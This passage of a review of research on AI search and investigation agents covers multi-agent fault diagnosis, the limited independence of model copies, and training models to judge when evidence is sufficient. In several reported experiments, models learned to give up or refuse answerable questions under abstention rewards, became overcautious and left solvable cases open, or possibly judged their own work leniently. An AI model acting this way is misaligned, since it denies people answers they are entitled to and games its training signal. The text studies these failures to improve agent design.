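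This model therefore judged its own progress poorly, and the wording of the question could make it search too much or too little. The programmed rule avoided both problems here, but it can only end a search, so it doesn't help when an agent decides to answer too early.

### Several analysts on one case

Several agents can also investigate separately, so that one agent's early idea does not influence the others. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, built such a system to find software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. In their early experiments, a single agent often accepted the cause suggested by the person who reported the problem, or settled on the first plausible explanation.

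The system first removes the reporter's theory from the description of the incident. Up to five analysts, all running on the same model, then work in separate sessions. One builds a tree of possible causes, one looks for unconventional explanations, one traces the program's code, and one checks recent code changes. The fifth sees the reporter's theory and must look for evidence for and against it. Every analyst must report counter-evidence or state that it found none. The system merges similar hypotheses and gives a higher rank to those that several analysts reached independently.

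Seegers and colleagues compared this system with a single agent on 12 past incidents, using the same model (Claude Sonnet 5) and tools. The system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, and the single agent's did in eight. When finer and coarser matches are also counted, the system did better in four cases, worse in two and equally well in six. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur about 69% of the time.

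The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the system and $0.94 for the single agent. A fairer comparison would run the single agent nine times per incident, for about the same money, and combine the results. The two setups also differed in their prompts and output formats, so we can't tell from the trial whether the counter-evidence field helped. An analyst can fill the field with "none found", so it could easily become a formality.

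Two cases support the way the system handles the reporter's theory. In one, a truck on a ramp sometimes drove onto an edge that it should have treated as a drop, because briefly exceeding a speed limit had switched off the search for dangerous terrain. The reporter had noticed the extra speed and blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's hypotheses followed this theory. An analyst that had not seen the theory found the actual cause, but only because the neutral description still mentioned the speed. In the other case, only the analyst that had seen the reporter's theory found the right explanation.

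Deleting users' guesses would therefore protect agents from wrong ones but lose the benefit of right ones. Both effects can be large, as they were for GPT-5.6 Luna in the invented-book experiment. Showing the guess to one agent and hiding it from another produces one answer made with the guess and one made without it, but a person or system still has to choose between them.

Adding agents does not always improve an investigation. Seegers and colleagues cite an analysis of 150 multi-agent runs in which poorly coordinated agents often repeated work, drifted off the task or added little to what one agent could do. In their own trial, the analyst that checked recent code changes produced a hypothesis in only one of 12 cases, and it was wrong. Running a single agent in a better program, such as Codex in the cloud-fault tests, may make it more thorough for less money than adding agents would.

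### Are copies of one model independent?

A second agent, like a second radiologist, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Copies of a model share the same training, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge and misjudge the same evidence. The truck analysts also relied on the same summary of events. They could still query the original data, but if the summary had left out the brief increase in speed, all of them might have missed its significance.

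Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and half of its errors come from a cause that all copies share. All the copies will then be wrong on at least 10% of questions, and adding more copies can't reduce that share. So agreement between copies is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers.

The truck trial gives mixed support for counting agreement. In nine cases, at least one expert accepted one of the system's top hypotheses, and in eight of these the highest-ranked accepted hypothesis came from two or more analysts. That would be good evidence for counting agreement only if the rejected hypotheses usually came from one analyst. Across all 36 top hypotheses, the system's scores had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings (0.02), although the scores were not designed for comparison between cases. In the ramp case, the rule lowered the right explanation to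 third place because only one analyst had found it.

A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent may also be too lenient. When language models judged the truck hypotheses, Claude Sonnet 5, which had produced them, accepted at least one hypothesis in nine cases, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in five. But the two human experts differed just as much. One accepted at least one hypothesis in four cases and the other in nine, the same nine as Claude. The trial therefore can't show whether Claude was favouring its own work.

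Separate copies have one kind of independence that doctors rarely achieve, because a fresh session contains nothing from the first agent's search. This should help when the error came from how the search unfolded, for example when a name that came up early was then used in every query. It should help less when the model lacks a fact or misreads a document, since another copy would probably do the same. A different model might be a better reviewer in those cases.

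The reviewer loses this advantage if it starts from the first agent's search record. Xiao and Yu showed agents a record of dead-end searches, described as either their own or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in how often the agents changed strategy. In the rabbi case, a second agent given only the question might have found Feldman, while one given the whole record to check would have started with a long list of searches for Fuchs.

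## Training agents to judge when evidence suffices

Instead of adding prompts, ledgers or second reviewers, a developer can retrain the model to judge evidence better without special instructions. Bi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, which had closed most of their accident cases whether or not the official investigators had found a cause. Training made the model much more careful about what it claimed, but hardly any better at finding causes. In this study and others, some rewards for caution taught models to withhold answers they could have given.

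### Learning from finished investigations

The researchers first needed examples of investigations that stopped at the right point. They gave GPT-6 Sol each case file and its official analysis, and asked it to plan an investigation that would reach the official outcome. A program rejected plans that cited evidence before requesting it. GPT-6 Sol then added a ledger marking each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened, and scored the result. Only 39% of the cases passed every check.

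After some additions, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 545 of these investigations, which made the model more likely to write what the examples contained. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table shows the main versions, including some that left out part of the training. The "drop" is how many percentage points less often a model closed a case without grounds for its conclusion than the control version did.

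| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Closed determined cases | Left undetermined cases open | Balanced accuracy | Drop without grounds | Overstated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 19% | 50% | 6 | 97% |
| Fine-tuned | 45% | 94% | 69% | 26 | 35% |
| Fine-tuned, no ledger in examples | 62% | 90% | 76% | 9 | 39% |
| Fine-tuned, no open cases in examples | 94% | 0% | 47% | 9 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for the decision | 81% | 85% | 83% | 16 | 38% |
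| Fine-tuned, then also rewarded for judged quality | 17% | 96% | 57% | 16 | 19% |

After fine-tuning, 43% of answers named the right cause without overstating it, up from 3%. The share that named the right cause, overstated or not, rose only from 54% to 56%, so nearly all of the improvement came from less overstatement. About 27% of the fine-tuned model's answers made no causal claim. About half of the rest were overstated, compared with nearly all of the original model's.

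However, the fine-tuned model was too cautious and left more than half of the determined cases open. It also named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open, while the original model did so in all ten of its open cases that the judge scored.

The model never left a case open when it was trained without examples of open cases. The smaller training set doesn't explain this, because a model trained on half of all the examples still left 94% of the undetermined cases open.

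Without the ledger, balanced accuracy was slightly higher, which could be due to chance, but the model's decisions depended much less on the evidence. The second difference is uncertain on the 23 main removal cases and clearer when the researchers included server faults. Asking the original model to keep a ledger had barely helped, so Qwen may have needed to see good examples of completed ledgers before it could use one.

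The training data also had a weakness. About 44% of the examples were server faults with no official report, so GPT-6 Sol had labelled whether each case should close. When it investigated the server cases in the test set from scratch, it closed only 5 of the 39 it had labelled as closed.

### Rewarding the right decision

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempted each case eight times. An attempt gained one point if its decision to close or not matched the case's label and lost one point if it didn't. Faults such as citing unread evidence carried small penalties. Training then made the better-scoring attempts more likely.

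This mostly corrected the excessive caution. The model closed 81% of the determined cases instead of 45%, and still left 85% of the undetermined ones open. Its balanced accuracy merely matched that of the rule that uses only a report's source. Within each source, where that rule scores 50%, the model improved from 60% to 74%. The researchers chose this version partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases, so its scores may be somewhat too high.

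But the model's decisions now depended less on the evidence. The drop shrank from 26 points to 16, and from 23 to 5 in the 20 cases where the removed information did not seem to appear elsewhere in the file. The model also discussed the main alternative explanation in 17% of its answers, down from 38%. The reward probably explains this, because a right decision earned the same point however the model reached it. Adding files with the grounds removed to the training data might help. Bi and colleagues began a run with such files but stopped it early and did not fully evaluate it.

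One case shows how the remaining caution could go wrong. A small plane lost power after the pilot switched to the left fuel tank. Investigators found that an added valve had been left on, which cut that tank off from the engine. The fine-tuned model misread the test of the valve and left the case open. The version trained with reinforcement learning read the test correctly but still treated the valve's role as unproven.

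Neither trained version clearly learned to judge in general when evidence is sufficient. In a test on 18 software faults of a kind absent from the training, all the cases should have been closed. The original model closed 94% of them, the fine-tuned one closed none, and the version with reinforcement learning closed 7%. Within any single unfamiliar kind of case, no model did clearly better than chance.

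### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Bi and colleagues also tried rewarding the quality of the answer, as judged by another model. When they counted this score on every attempt, the model soon closed only 17% of the determined cases. It also had the lowest rate of overstatement, so it would have seemed the best version if only caution had been measured. The researchers suggest that when all eight attempts at a case reached the wrong decision, the quality score still ranked them, and training reinforced the best-written wrong answer. Counting quality only when the decision was right avoided the collapse, but balanced accuracy reached just 73%.

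Ordinary training discourages search agents from saying "I don't know." According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers mostly train leading search agents with a reward of one for a matching answer and zero for anything else. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after training that rewarded only correct answers. The model was told to say "I don't know" if it could not solve a question. Accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 19% to 4%.

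They then tried to correct this by giving the model half a point for "I don't know" whenever none of its attempts at a question was right. The model began to give that answer instead of working on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less. To prevent this, they switch off most of the reward until accuracy stops improving. After that, they withhold it on questions where the model's attempts still produce many different answers.

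Penalties for wrong answers can fail in a similar way. Under Kalai and colleagues' confidence target of 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine points, a model that is right half the time would average 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 points by answering everything and zero by refusing everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under certain conditions such a model will drift towards refusing everything, even questions it could answer with enough confidence.

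This can happen when the model's decisions about different questions share parameters, so that discouraging bad answers also discourages good ones. If p is the probability of answering, the training signal about whether to answer is proportional to

p(1 − p)

which approaches zero as refusals take over. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, but its pull on this decision shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward rises from negative to zero, which looks like progress. In an experiment with a small model, Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps it had stopped answering questions it could still solve. They recommend making the model always give an answer and a confidence level, rewarding it for accuracy in both, and deciding only afterwards how much confidence an answer needs.

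The reward for the closing decision avoids this trap because the researchers drew determined and undetermined cases equally often, so a model that left every case open would average zero, as would one that closed every case. They could balance the cases only because each was labeled as determined or undetermined, and questions on the open web rarely are. Liu and colleagues treat a question as beyond the model if every attempt fails, but this method cannot distinguish a question with no available answer from one the model has not yet learned to solve.

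Training a model to abstain on single questions did not help it investigate. Bi and colleagues tested Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way, and its balanced accuracy was 28%, compared with 39% for its base model. Both models often ended without a decision, so they may have been too weak for a long investigation. A larger model might transfer the skill better.

### Pairs that differ in one answer

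A model can also learn the wrong rule from good examples, such as stopping when a conversation is long because successful ones usually end late. *CaRT* uses matched pairs of simulated doctor-patient conversations to try to prevent this. The researchers looked for points where one more answer raised another model's chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled these "terminate". They then replaced the last question with a less useful one, so that the chance stayed below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". Both conversations have the same number of questions, so a model can't use length to tell them apart.

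Ordinary fine-tuning taught a 3-billion-parameter model to stop as conversations got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. When trained on the pairs, the model tended to stop just after the useful answer arrived. Its stopping points also allowed more correct diagnoses than asking a fixed number of questions equal to its average. On unfamiliar skin conditions this advantage was smaller, while the original model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than asking a fixed number of questions.

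The researchers also trained a model on examples that included written reasons for each decision. On a test of 102 conversations, this model judged correctly whether to stop 66% of the time, compared with 85% for the model trained on pairs alone and 57% for the original model. In other tests, the reasons helped a little.

"Enough evidence" here means enough for one particular model to make the diagnosis, so a better diagnostician might need fewer questions. The method is still promising for search agents, because its pairs closely resemble the full and reduced case files that Bi and colleagues used to test their models.

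### Learning to look for counterexamples

CaRT leaves the choice of questions to a separate model. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models to make that choice. They had Qwen3 models play the number-rule game with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, recorded the tests the models proposed, and fine-tuned models to propose the same tests under ordinary instructions. They did not train the models to imitate the guesses at the rule, so the training targeted how the models tested their ideas.

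The 32-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 41% to 64%, about as high as with the prompt itself (61%). The 8-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 21% to 35%, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. The smaller model reached 44% when it learned from the larger model's ordinary tests, and 59% when it learned from those made with the prompt. Imitating a stronger model therefore helped, and the prompt seems to have helped further.

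The researchers then tested the models on two tasks outside the training. On the first, working out which objects switch on a machine, the larger model improved from 57% to 77%, while the smaller one hardly changed. On the second, mathematics, the models could retry up to five times after a wrong answer. The smaller model's final score rose from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger model's gains were small enough that they could be due to chance, perhaps because it already solved most of the problems in one set. Some of the training evidently carried over, but neither model improved clearly on both tasks. The models were also told when their mathematics answers were wrong, which an agent that has settled on a false answer would not normally know.

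### When a trained agent keeps checking

*KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, describes a search agent trained by reinforcement learning on questions about large document collections. The researchers examined 87 questions for which the agent had found every necessary document both before and after training. Before training, in runs that ended in a wrong answer, the agent made an average of 134 further searches after finding the last of these documents. Training cut this to 57, and accuracy on the 87 questions rose from 53% to 71%. On these questions, the untrained agent's main problem was using the evidence it had found.

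The trained agent still did some checking. In one run, it found the right answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches. The researchers say such searches typically serve to verify the conditions or increase confidence. In another case, it answered without confirming the last of five conditions, after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. Ko and colleagues would call the answers in both attempts underverified. The original agent kept trying to verify all five conditions in that case until it used up its 200 steps, and never answered.

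Training also made the agent give up early more often. On one question about sports statistics, it found the figures it needed but stopped without answering, apparently because it was looking for a ready-made total instead of calculating one. The researchers suspect that the agent learned to associate short searches with correct answers. This would be a shortcut based on length, as in the CaRT experiment, but in the opposite direction.

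Developers who directly penalise unnecessary searches risk making premature closure worse. *SAAS* (2026) compares attempts with and without search to identify questions the model can answer unaided. It trains the model to reason first and adds search penalties only afterwards, so that the model does not earn rewards simply by searching too little.

### Why training a model differs from teaching a doctor

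Teaching doctors about biases has shown little benefit, but after a seminar they still have to remember the advice and recognise when it applies. Fine-tuning Qwen on two passes through 545 complete investigations changed the parameters that produce its decisions, so it did not have to recall advice. Each example also showed when to stop, whereas a doctor may never find out that a diagnosis was premature if the patient goes elsewhere.

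The experiment with Brazilian residents is a closer medical comparison. The residents became better at resisting misleading findings, but only for the diseases they had practised telling apart. Qwen's improvement was also mostly limited to the kinds of case it had trained on. However, Qwen had mainly learned to claim less, whereas the residents had learned which findings separate one disease from another.
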